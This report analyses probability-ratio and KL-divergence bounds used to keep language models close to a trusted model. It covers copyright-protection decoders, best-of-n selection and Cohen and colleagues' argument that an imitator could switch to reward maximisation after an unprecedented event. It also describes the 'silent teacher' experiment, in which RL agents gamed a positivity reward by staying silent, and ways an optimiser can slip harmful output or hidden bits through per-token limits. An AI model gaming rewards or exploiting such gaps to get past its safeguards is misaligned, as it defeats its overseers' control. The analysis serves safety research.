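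The last two columns assume base-2 logarithms, as the paper states. But the entropies nearly match the losses, which are usually computed with natural logarithms for such models. If the divergences also use natural logarithms, the overlaps are 60% and 80%, and the totals are 44% larger.

Vyas and colleagues compare the divergence with the entropy, the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model. For the larger models, the divergence is 7% of the entropy. Each additional token lowers a safe model's log-probability of reproducing a given passage by about 3.2 bits on average, but raises the allowance by only 0.228 bits. Exact copying should therefore become less likely as the passage gets longer. They call this a crude interpretation, since it assumes both quantities stay near their averages throughout the passage.

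The comparison is much less reassuring for harm that doesn't depend on exact wording. If a benign model gives dangerous advice once in a billion times, the margin is 30 bits whether the advice fills one page or ten. At 0.228 bits per token, the allowance exceeds the margin after 131 tokens.

Averages can also hide a few tokens with very large ratios. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* measured the same per-token limit on models fine-tuned on abstracts of mathematics papers. The 99th percentile was 11.6 nats, a factor of roughly 110,000. One such token uses as much allowance as 73 average tokens in the larger C4 models.

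The study attributes such values to memorisation, which sharply raises the probability of one token and lowers that of every other. To correct for this, it compares relative probabilities, dividing each token's probability by the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary before taking the minimum. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, and one model gives a memorised token 91% while the other gives every token 10%. The ordinary rule gives the memorised token 53%, and the relative version gives it 15%. This change lowered the 99th percentile to 0.98, and smoothing most tokens towards a shared base model lowered it to 0.004.

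Adding up values of 0.004 per token doesn't give a limit on harmful output, even though the total over 500 tokens would be just 2 nats. The two lower figures measure differences in relative probability, while the event bound requires the likelihood ratio itself. To convert one into the other, the paper multiplies by a ratio of two geometric means, which varies with the prompt.

In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on medical abstracts and combined them token by token. They estimated the KL divergence of whole passages directly, by generating samples and averaging the log-likelihood ratios. The estimate grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, could reduce it. Because an average over samples can easily miss a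 rare text with a huge ratio, these results describe typical outputs better than worst cases.

### Plausible tokens chosen by an optimiser

Requiring every token to have some minimum probability under the benign model has very different results depending on what chooses among the tokens that pass.

Random sampling is the milder case. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then draws from those. If the software applies this to the benign model, rescaling makes each remaining token at most 1/0.95 times as probable as before. Over 500 tokens, the text's log-probability again rises by at most 37 bits.

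An optimiser, any process that picks the text scoring best on some objective, can do far more with the same tokens. Suppose two tokens pass the limit at every step and the benign model gives each of them a probability of 50%. There are then 2⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, and the optimiser can return any one of them with certainty. It controls 500 bits, one per token, without using an implausible token. That is enough to encode a 256-bit encryption key or about 60 characters of ordinary text.

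Steering a text towards harm takes fewer bits than spelling out a secret. Suppose random sampling from a model produces a harmful text once in a trillion attempts. An optimiser that can find such texts returns one every time, and this uses only about 40 of the 500 bits that the per-token limits allow over the whole text.

A 10% threshold on token probability can allow as many as ten tokens at each step, which gives the optimiser up to 3.3 bits of choice per token and more than 1,600 bits over 500 tokens. Only a threshold above 50% would remove the choice, because two tokens can't both exceed it. But real text has many places where no single word is that likely, and at the first one the system would have no permitted token.

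Even without an attacker, training a model to earn high scores from users favours some plausible wordings over others. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, also returns one text with certainty, even when the model's distribution gives that text a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶. A limit on the distribution therefore holds for the model's output only if the software samples from that distribution.

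### Quantilizers and the number of choices

How much selection can raise an output's probability depends on how often the selector chooses. Taylor designed the quantilizer for agents whose objective leaves out things their operators care about. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer that draws once from the best fraction f of complete plans makes each of them 1/f times as probable as in the trusted distribution. For the top 10%, this is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 bits, regardless of how many steps a plan has.

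If the agent instead chooses among the top 10% of actions at each of T steps, each step can multiply a plan's probability by up to 10, and all the steps together can multiply it by up to (1/f)^T. Suppose the trusted distribution gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million. Choosing a whole plan once raises that to at most one in 100,000. Choosing separately at each of six steps allows a factor of a million, so the disaster could be certain. With f = ½, each step can add one bit, as it did when two tokens passed the threshold.

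Language models have a close relative of the quantilizer in best-of-n sampling. The model writes n complete drafts, and a scoring program returns one of them. Vijayavallabh proves that if the benign model writes the drafts, the result stays within a factor of n of that model, however the program scores them. As with consensus sampling, a text can reach the user only if it is one of the drafts, so

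q(y) ≤ n · p(y).

With 64 drafts the limit is 6 bits, whether the text is a sentence or a novel, because the scoring program only picks one of the 64. Even so, when Vijayavallabh deliberately trained benign models on protected passages, choosing among 64 drafts increased their copying by up to seven times.

The program can also select a text in stages. If it chooses among 64 continuations for every ten tokens, a 200-token text involves 20 choices and the limit rises to 120 bits. Choosing among 64 candidates for every token would raise it to 1,200 bits. More frequent choices can also improve the text. In one comparison, an AI judge scored texts selected ten tokens at a time 0.04 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than texts selected from 64 whole drafts.

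A limit on the probability of complete texts doesn't limit how a text continues after an improbable opening. Vijayavallabh corrects an earlier draft on this point with an example of two-token texts. The benign model starts with the token 1 once in a million times, and then writes a second 1 once in a thousand times. A scoring program chooses between two candidate texts. It ranks 11 above every other text, but ranks the common text 00 above 10. The text 11 is still at most twice as probable as under the benign model. But if the returned text starts with 1, the next token is also 1 with probability 99.95%, about a thousand times the benign rate.

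### Keeping a running total

A token-level system can at least track how much of its limit it has already used. The log-likelihood ratio of the text so far is a sum with one term per token, so updating it takes almost no computation.

CP-Fuse uses such totals to decide how much weight to give each of two models. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, designed it for models trained on separate sets of protected works. If the text so far is much more probable under one model, that model has probably contributed more to it, and CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other. For each model, it adds the log-likelihood ratio accumulated so far to the KL divergence of the next token. It then picks the next-token distribution that minimizes the larger of the two sums. The solution is a weighted product of the two models' probabilities.

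Abad and colleagues prove that whenever the text so far is more probable under one model, CP-Fuse either draws the next token from the other model alone or chooses a distribution that makes the expected log-probability of the extended text equal under both models. For the memorised text, this balancing property would counteract the growing certainty that led the simple token-level rule to reproduce it. But the property concerns an average over the next token and gives no fixed number of bits for a complete text, so an operator can't use it in the event bound.

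The experiments were a demanding test because Abad and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 50 passes over its own 3,000 examples, until it had memorized them, and then prompted it with the beginnings of those examples. The table shows the average length in characters of exact copies among the 5% of outputs with the most copying. All figures are for examples from the first model's half of the data.

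| System | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Token-level rule, geometric mean | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model trained on the other half only | 43 | 42 | 26 |

The simple token-level rule removed most of the copying but still left long extracts, while CP-Fuse copied almost as little as a model that had never seen the examples. CP-Fuse did this without losing quality, solving 47% of the programming problems in the APPS collection, against 43% and 42% for the two original models. The main tests used greedy decoding, which a bound on random sampling wouldn't cover, but Abad and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with random sampling.

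CP-Fuse has no history to use at the first token of a reply. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* exploited this by asking for synthetic ten-digit ID numbers one token at a time. The attack recovered 34% of the complete numbers from CP-Fuse, the same number as from the geometric-mean rule without history.

He and colleagues' method, anchored decoding, sets a numerical budget for the whole text. It combines a strong model that may have memorised protected works with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text, which serves as the benign model. The operator sets an allowance of k nats per token and a maximum length T, so the total budget is K = kT. At each token, the method blends the two models with a weighted geometric mean and moves as close to the strong model as the allowance permits. It carries forward any allowance left unused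 where the models agree, so that it can use more at later tokens where they disagree.

If the strong model assigns some words of the prompt a much higher probability than the benign model does, it may have memorised the source. The method can then start with a deduction from how far the reply may diverge from the benign model, which keeps the two close at first. He et al. found that copying tends to start early in a reply.

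The running total of divergences never exceeds K for any sequence of tokens, so the KL divergence of the whole text can't exceed K either. As with any limit on KL divergence, a single text can still have a much larger ratio.

He and colleagues tested the method with a 1.8-billion-parameter benign model and Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model. They looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the strong model's excess copying relative to the benign model. With the best of these settings, web searches supported 53% of the claims in the generated biographies, compared with 9% for the benign model alone, and generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with the strong model. Carrying the allowance forward worked better than setting a fixed limit per token or letting the strong model write freely until the whole budget was used.

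The budget was too large to guarantee much. At k = 3, which Vijayavallabh identifies as the method's published setting, a 200-token reply has a budget of 600 nats, almost three times the surprisal of the typical protected passage. The budget exceeded the surprisal of each of the 758 passages in the study. At k = 0.5, the guarantee has some effect, but it only limits the probability of a typical 50-token extract to 63%.

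The method still suppresses copying well in practice. Across nine pairs of models, copying began only when the allowance per token reached 88% to 117% of the passage's average surprisal per token. The formal guarantee was already void at those settings, so operators have only experimental evidence that the protection works there.

A stricter version can guarantee the event bound for a whole text. It deducts the actual log-likelihood ratio of each token it draws and never allows a token whose ratio would exceed the remaining budget. Every complete text stays within the total, so a budget of 10 bits means R = 1,024 at any length. Once the budget is used up, no token can be more probable than under the benign model. Since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, they must be identical, so the rest of the text comes from the benign model.

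Better scheduling of the budget can't avoid this problem. Vijayavallabh proves that with a total KL budget of K, the expected number of tokens at which the divergence exceeds ε is at most K/ε. With a budget of 6 bits, or 4.16 nats, at most 42 tokens on average can diverge by more than 0.1 nats, even in a text of 20,000 tokens. Imitating the strong model on ordinary prompts used 0.857 nats per token, so 6 bits would cover about five tokens. A token-level method therefore either has a budget that grows with the text or follows the benign model almost everywhere.

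Best-of-64 sampling also stays within 6 bits, but it uses them in one comparison of finished drafts. In Vijayavallabh's main test, an AI judge scored the chosen draft 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a single draft from the benign model. Anchored decoding at k = 0.5 made no detectable difference. The judge gave the same verdict on only about a third of pairs when the order of the two texts changed, but a more consistent judge also favoured selection. The 64 drafts used about 22 times as much computing capacity as anchored decoding on a server that runs only the benign model, and selection did worse when both methods used the same capacity.

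Selection also can't supply knowledge that the benign model lacks. On trivia questions, selection reached 19% accuracy, compared with 62% for anchored decoding. But anchored decoding needed a budget of 480 nats for a 24-token answer to do this, which was enough to run the strong model unchanged.

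## Harmful text that the benign model also finds likely

All of these limits compare the deployed system with a benign model, so none of them can guarantee a lower risk than that model has. If the benign model returns harmful output for a prompt 2% of the time, a ratio limit of R = 4 permits the deployed system to do so up to 8% of the time. Tightening the limit to R = 1 lowers this only to 2%, the benign model's own rate. In general, the event bound reaches 1 and rules out nothing once the benign risk reaches 1/R, which is 25% for R = 4.

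Kalai and colleagues must therefore assume that their safe models' risk is far below 1/R. This assumption is realistic for planted vulnerabilities but much harder to defend for misuse, where the user wants the harmful output and the model may comply.

A low risk under the benign model is also hard to verify. An operator who wants a risk below one in a million at R = 4 needs the benign model's risk to be below one in four million. Showing this by sampling, with 95% confidence, would take about 12 million outputs for a single prompt, with no harmful ones among them. Someone would also have to recognise harm in those outputs, and the main attraction of the bound was that it avoided this need.

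A benign model may give harmful text a high probability because the text is harmful only when used in certain ways, or because the prompt makes harmful text a natural continuation. The model may also imitate trustworthy people but be unable to rule out things they would never do.

### Ordinary text with a harmful use

*AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay on the misuse of language models, uses phishing emails as its main example. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent project deadline and ask them to open a link, and honest colleagues send the same email every day. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

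The event bound can't separate the two cases either. Its unsafe set contains texts, so an email is either in the set or outside it, whoever sends it. Suppose the prompt asks for a deadline reminder with a link. If the unsafe set includes all such reminders, the benign model's risk is close to 100% and the bound is useless. If the set leaves them out, the bound may still hold for other harms but offers no protection against phishing. Honest models assign the email high probability, so a smaller R would not help and nothing would trigger abstention in consensus sampling.

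The essay applies the same argument to biology and disinformation. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay allows for exceptions, including sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, which are a problem however they are used. Copyright, the problem these bounds were first developed for, is therefore one of the cases they suit best.

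To distinguish a phisher from a colleague, a system needs information that isn't in the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes verifying users' credentials, such as their institution, and sorting outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology. The system then returns an output only to users whose credentials match the output's category. In this report's terms, the credentials become part of the prompt, so the unsafe set can differ between a virologist and an anonymous user. The bound improves only if the benign model also treats the two users differently.

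### Prompts that make harm the natural continuation

A language model learns from documents in which each part fits what came before, so if a prompt contains nine steps of a ten-step procedure for making a poison, the tenth step is a likely continuation. A prompt can also make harmful text likely by presenting the request as a scene from a thriller, or as a conversation in which an assistant has already agreed to help. The deployed system may then produce the harmful text with the same probability as the benign model, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

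The benign risk therefore has to be low for the prompt the user actually sends, because a low average can hide individual prompts with high risk. Suppose one in a million ordinary prompts leads the benign model to produce harmful output half the time, and the others never do. The average risk is one in two million, but an attacker who finds such a prompt faces a benign model with a risk of one in two. With R = 4, the bound for that prompt guarantees nothing.

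Another weakness of limits that hold on average over a set of prompts is that they don't cover other prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a model trained with a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the expected KL divergence over a fixed set of prompts is at most κ nats, the rate of harmful output on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats thus allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. But the training penalty applied to prompts with a guardrail, so it provides no limit for plain chat, which has no guardrail. Consensus sampling avoids this particular problem because it computes the models' probabilities for each new prompt.

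### Imitators and the people they imitate

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program assigns each output a reward and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward never captures everything the developers want, so they usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes this combination as typical of current methods and states that training without such a constraint often leads to meaningless text.

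The penalty can also look like a safety measure. The starting model has learned to predict what people write, and people rarely do anything outrageous, so a system that stays close to the model should rarely do so either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this reasoning fails for a sufficiently capable system. (The first author is Michael K. Cohen, not the Cohen who wrote about copyright.)

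The starting model only imitates the people whom developers trust. Training ensures that the model rarely gives low probability to what people do, but it does much less to prevent the model from giving some probability to things people would never do. Suppose people never delete a colleague's files, but the model gives this a probability of 1%. Measured on what people do, this error adds only about 0.01 nats per decision to the model's loss. A deployed system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it and deletes the files 1% of the time, yet its divergence from the people is infinite. Under a ratio limit of R = 4, the system could delete them 4% of the time.

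A careful imitator has good reason to assign some probability to such acts, because an imitator that gave zero probability to everything absent from its data would often be wrong. For example, data about a million ordinary working days contain little evidence of what an employee would do if every computer in the company failed at once.

This is fairly harmless as long as the software samples from the imitator, because unlikely acts remain unlikely. In a separate paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. The danger comes from an optimiser that can search among the acts the imitator has not ruled out.

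### A switch that costs its price only once

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction with unlimited computing power. The imitator treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people choose their actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so each additional bit halves the weight. The imitator adjusts these weights according to how well each program predicted the data, and its own prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

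Let E be an event that has never happened before and takes only a short program to recognise. The proof compares human-like hypotheses with altered versions of them:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a reward maximiser.
2. The second version is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large.
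3. Until E happens, both versions make identical predictions. No amount of data about people can change the ratio of their weights.
4. This is true of every program, so when E happens, the altered versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

From then on, with ξ for the imitator and π for the reward maximiser, every sequence of actions a satisfies

ξ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(a).

The extra length Δ has four parts: the length of a program that recognises E, the length of the reward function, the length of a number that sets how good a plan must be for the search to accept it, and a constant for the search procedure. Δ does not depend on how long the reward maximiser acts or how little its actions resemble human behaviour. The total KL divergence therefore stays below Δ bits for as long as the system runs.

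The inequality holds for each sequence separately, so the reward maximiser would also pass a stricter measure of divergence, such as a whole-output ratio limit with R = 2^Δ.

A small example shows why the reward maximiser's actions are improbable under the imitator only at first. Suppose Δ is 20, so the altered hypotheses have about one millionth of the weight when E happens. At every step the reward maximiser takes an action that has a 10% probability under the ordinary hypotheses. Each action multiplies the weight of the altered hypotheses relative to the ordinary ones by ten. The weights are about equal after six actions, and after ten the altered hypotheses have about 10,000 times as much weight. By then the imitator assigns a high probability to the reward maximiser's next action. The first few actions each add about 3.3 bits of surprisal, later ones add almost none, and the total is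 20 bits whether the system takes ten more actions or ten thousand.

More training data would help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event of someone's past month with the simplest new event of their second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies only on the passage of time, since reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is a new event with a very short description, and there is always another such milestone ahead. An agent willing to wait could imitate people until one arrives and keep its whole divergence budget for afterwards.

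The theorem is worrying only if a near-maximal reward is dangerous, as it could be for an agent able to seize control of its own reward signal. It also requires a budget of Δ bits. Cohen and colleagues call the search procedure's constant small, but even a compact program for searching through plans could take hundreds of bits. A limit of R = 4 over the system's whole lifetime would still cap the risk at four times the imitator's, but it would leave the system almost unable to learn from its reward, much as a budget of 6 bits covered only about five tokens of imitating a stronger model.

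Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the reward, even if the benign model is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the benign model assigns zero probability.

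### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. The base version was trained only to predict text. It wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a student and a teacher, and its predictions for the teacher's lines served as the benign model. An agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the probabilities of the teacher's tokens. The agent's reward was a separate program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

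The agents learned to say nothing as the teacher, though being kind and encouraging would also have been a way to earn this reward. After several empty lines from the teacher, the student's lines became empty too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so more of them fit into an episode. The agent with a budget of 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and that agent was silent less consistently. Both agents used much of their budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little of it.

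The teaching also got worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82%.

A system that always behaves in a certain way can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if that model gives the behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the agent was probably more than 10 nats away from the people in the training data, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. This inference rests on their judgement, since they did not count such conversations. The comparison is also less exact for an agent that was silent only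 some of the time.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the episodes to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies still stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. They advise developers to pay attention to total divergence instead of divergence per token. Averaged over the original 256 tokens, even the 20-nat budget is 0.08 nats per token, less than a sixth of the 0.5 nats at which anchored decoding made no detectable difference to quality.

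The experiment supports only parts of the theory. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues considered both the model and the reinforcement learning too weak to produce the failure that the theorem describes. Silence was a simple strategy, but not because it earned a high reward, so the experiment did not test their claim that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple. They trained only seven agents and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Mixtral may also have given silence a high probability simply because language models readily continue any pattern already in a text, and a run of empty lines is a very easy pattern to continue.

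### Small averages and rare extremes

The student's replies could earn a reward of at most 1 each. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes another way a limit on KL divergence can fail if the reward has no ceiling. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Rare departures from the benign model add little to KL divergence, even when they are extreme. If the benign model produces some output with a tiny probability q, and the deployed system produces it with a larger but still small probability α, the divergence grows by about α · ln(α/q) nats. This total stays small because α is small and the logarithm grows slowly as q shrinks.

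Suppose rewards under the benign model start at 1 and exceed any higher value t with probability 1/t². The average reward is then 2, and a reward above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². A system that raises this probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average reward while diverging from the benign model by only about 0.002 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above one billion instead can produce the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0000025 nats. The larger the rewards, the less the system has to diverge for the same increase in its average. If the huge rewards come from errors in the scoring program, the system's output is no more useful to people than before.

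Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence from the benign model does not limit the average reward whenever the reward has a heavy tail under that model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With a light tail, a small KL divergence does limit the average reward. If the errors in the reward are also independent of true quality, optimisation under a KL penalty can improve quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

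Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found reward distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with exceptional rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. This is reassuring about those two models, but they warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

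A whole-output ratio limit rules out this failure. In the invented case, the system makes the rewards above one million 10⁸ times as probable, while a limit of R = 4 would cap its average reward at 8. The choice of limit also matters for the switch after an unprecedented event. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a limit of 2 bits on max divergence keeps the system's probability of switching to at most 2⁻⁹⁸, whereas a limit of 2 bits on KL divergence would let it switch in about 2% of its lifetimes.

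### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's average with a minimum, a remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to act.

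Suppose two hypotheses about how an office clerk responds to an odd request are plausible. Under the first, the clerk calls a manager 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. Under the second, the clerk calls a manager 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time, and deletes the files 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator calls a manager 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time, asks for help 10% of the time, and never deletes the files. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the deletion some probability, and an optimiser could then raise that probability.

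The guarantee is simple once the true hypothesis is in the plausible set. The minimum can't then exceed the true probability of any action. With ν for the pessimistic imitator, μ for the trusted people and q for a system that obeys the ratio limit,

q(y) ≤ R · ν(y) ≤ R · μ(y).

The event bound therefore applies relative to the people themselves, and the same argument works for a KL divergence budget. If the people would never do something, the system will not do it either. As in consensus sampling, the system must leave the missing probability unused, because rescaling would invalidate the first step of the argument.

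A hypothesis counts as plausible if it has at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more credible hypotheses, where α is a parameter. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is safer but admits more hypotheses, which leads to more requests for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator used about half a million hypotheses, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. No client left in 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator requested help about 487 times per run, although most steps needed no recommendation.

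The theorem about requests for help is far less encouraging than this simulation. It bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, which is enough to show that requests eventually become rare. If all hypotheses in the travel example start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to indicate how much of a person's time the imitator would need in practice.

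In a discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the method, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If there are many wrong hypotheses and each disagrees with the truth about a different decision, the imitator has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate only one hypothesis. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a realistic model of a human. Cohen replied that this scenario was far-fetched, at least at the start, because a single paragraph of real text would contradict at least half of the hypotheses that begin with more weight than the truth, so their number would fall exponentially. The disagreement is then about the hypotheses that remain after this early phase, especially how much weight belongs to those that predict people well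 until a moment when an error would be catastrophic.

Nobody can run the imitator in its general form, because it would have to rank every possible program by how well it explains the data. Restricting the hypotheses to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but it would still be far too slow to use. The proof also assumes that one hypothesis describes the trusted people exactly, which no practical model of a person does. For these reasons, Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy on language models, although they had tested the problem on them.

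### What an ensemble can replace

The obvious substitute for the set of plausible hypotheses is an ensemble of a few separately trained models. Software can easily take the minimum probability the models give each action and ask for help with the remaining probability. This reproduces the pessimistic imitator's behavior but not the reason for trusting it, because no theorem ensures that any member is as cautious as the trusted people in a new situation. Five models trained on the same data with the same method may all give a catastrophic act a probability of one in a thousand, in which case the minimum is also one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

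Developers already use ensembles in a similar way for rewards. They train several reward models and use the lowest score, which, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, works as long as at least one of them does not overestimate the true reward. The price can be worse performance, because a single overly strict model can veto a good output. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this rule and milder ones are special cases or approximations of one formula,

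effective reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution. A very small β gives the lowest plausible reward, and a very large one gives the average.

Training a system on cautious reward estimates doesn't restore a likelihood bound. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a system trained on a pessimistic reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one, but moved far from its starting model. Such a system may behave well, but its likelihood ratios can be very large, so the event bound gives no assurance about harms that the reward model overlooks.

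Developers who want better performance can have reason to do the opposite of what the pessimistic imitator does. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens the penalty at tokens where the starting model is unsure, to encourage exploration, and reports better results than with the standard penalty. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests that an optimiser could exploit the starting model's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations.

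*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a more recent theoretical proposal, uses unprecedented events to trigger a handover to a trusted mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Long experience of good rewards makes such a low reward seem unlikely in familiar situations. After a simple unprecedented event, however, hypotheses that everything will now go wrong still have considerable weight, for the same reason as the altered hypotheses in the earlier theorem. The agent's expected reward drops, and once it falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over.

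Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes a simple event before a mentor has done so. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this agent can pursue its reward freely most of the time, and it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor. But the required L doubles with each bit needed to describe the event. If the description takes 100 bits, including a fixed overhead, L has to be about 10³⁰. The bound on how often the mentor must step in grows in proportion to L, so with L this large, the bound would allow the mentor to act at every step of any realistic lifetime.

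The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as dangerous ones. It might build a successor without the same safeguard, and a mentor who took over afterwards could be powerless to stop that successor.

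## Bounds on meanings instead of exact wordings

Suppose a safeguard keeps the probability of each harmful text below 10⁻¹². If the same harmful advice can be worded in 10¹¹ ways, the system can still give it in almost one answer in ten. The event bound prevents this because it limits the total probability of all the wordings. But it compares exact texts. Two honest models that give the same advice in different words put almost no probability on the same texts, so consensus sampling has to abstain. A bound on meanings would let such models agree.

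### A certificate for each text

A published guarantee for language models shows how much depends on whether a limit covers texts or sets of texts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to keep a chatbot on its subject whatever prompt an attacker finds, so that a health service's assistant can't be talked into advising on tax fraud. Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the software returns it if

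log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k · N.

Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines. G doesn't receive the prompt, so no prompt can change the value of G(y) for a given answer. An accepted answer satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), and L has at most T attempts. For every prompt, the system therefore returns y with probability at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

Emde and colleagues tested this certificate on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the rule rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three settings, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

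To get a certificate for a whole subject area, they take the largest certificate of any text in a finite sample of off-topic texts. Keeping this value at 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of on-topic medical answers. They also scored the system on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and the rule would have accepted the correct full-length answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

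The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, not their combined probability. Emde and colleagues write down the sum but don't use it, because the forbidden set grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe it precisely. In their example, a system handles ten requests per second, its operator can tolerate one off-topic response a year, and they recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. With 315 million requests a year, that limits any one text to about one appearance every three years, but 1,000 forbidden texts could together appear 315 times a year without violating it.

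An operator could bound the total probability of the forbidden texts without listing them. If none is longer than N tokens, the total is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(F), where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing anything forbidden. But the factor 2^(kN) can be enormous. In the medical experiment, k = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic texts, and it allows a factor of 41 per token, or about 10⁸⁰ for a 50-token answer. No practical language model goes off topic rarely enough to make the bound small.

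The allowance grows with length because a fixed limit would reject every long answer, on topic or not. In an example from the paper, L gives each token of an on-topic text a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, so the ratio of the two doubles with every token. VALID checks the text only once, when it is finished, but it still has the weakness of allowances that add up token by token.

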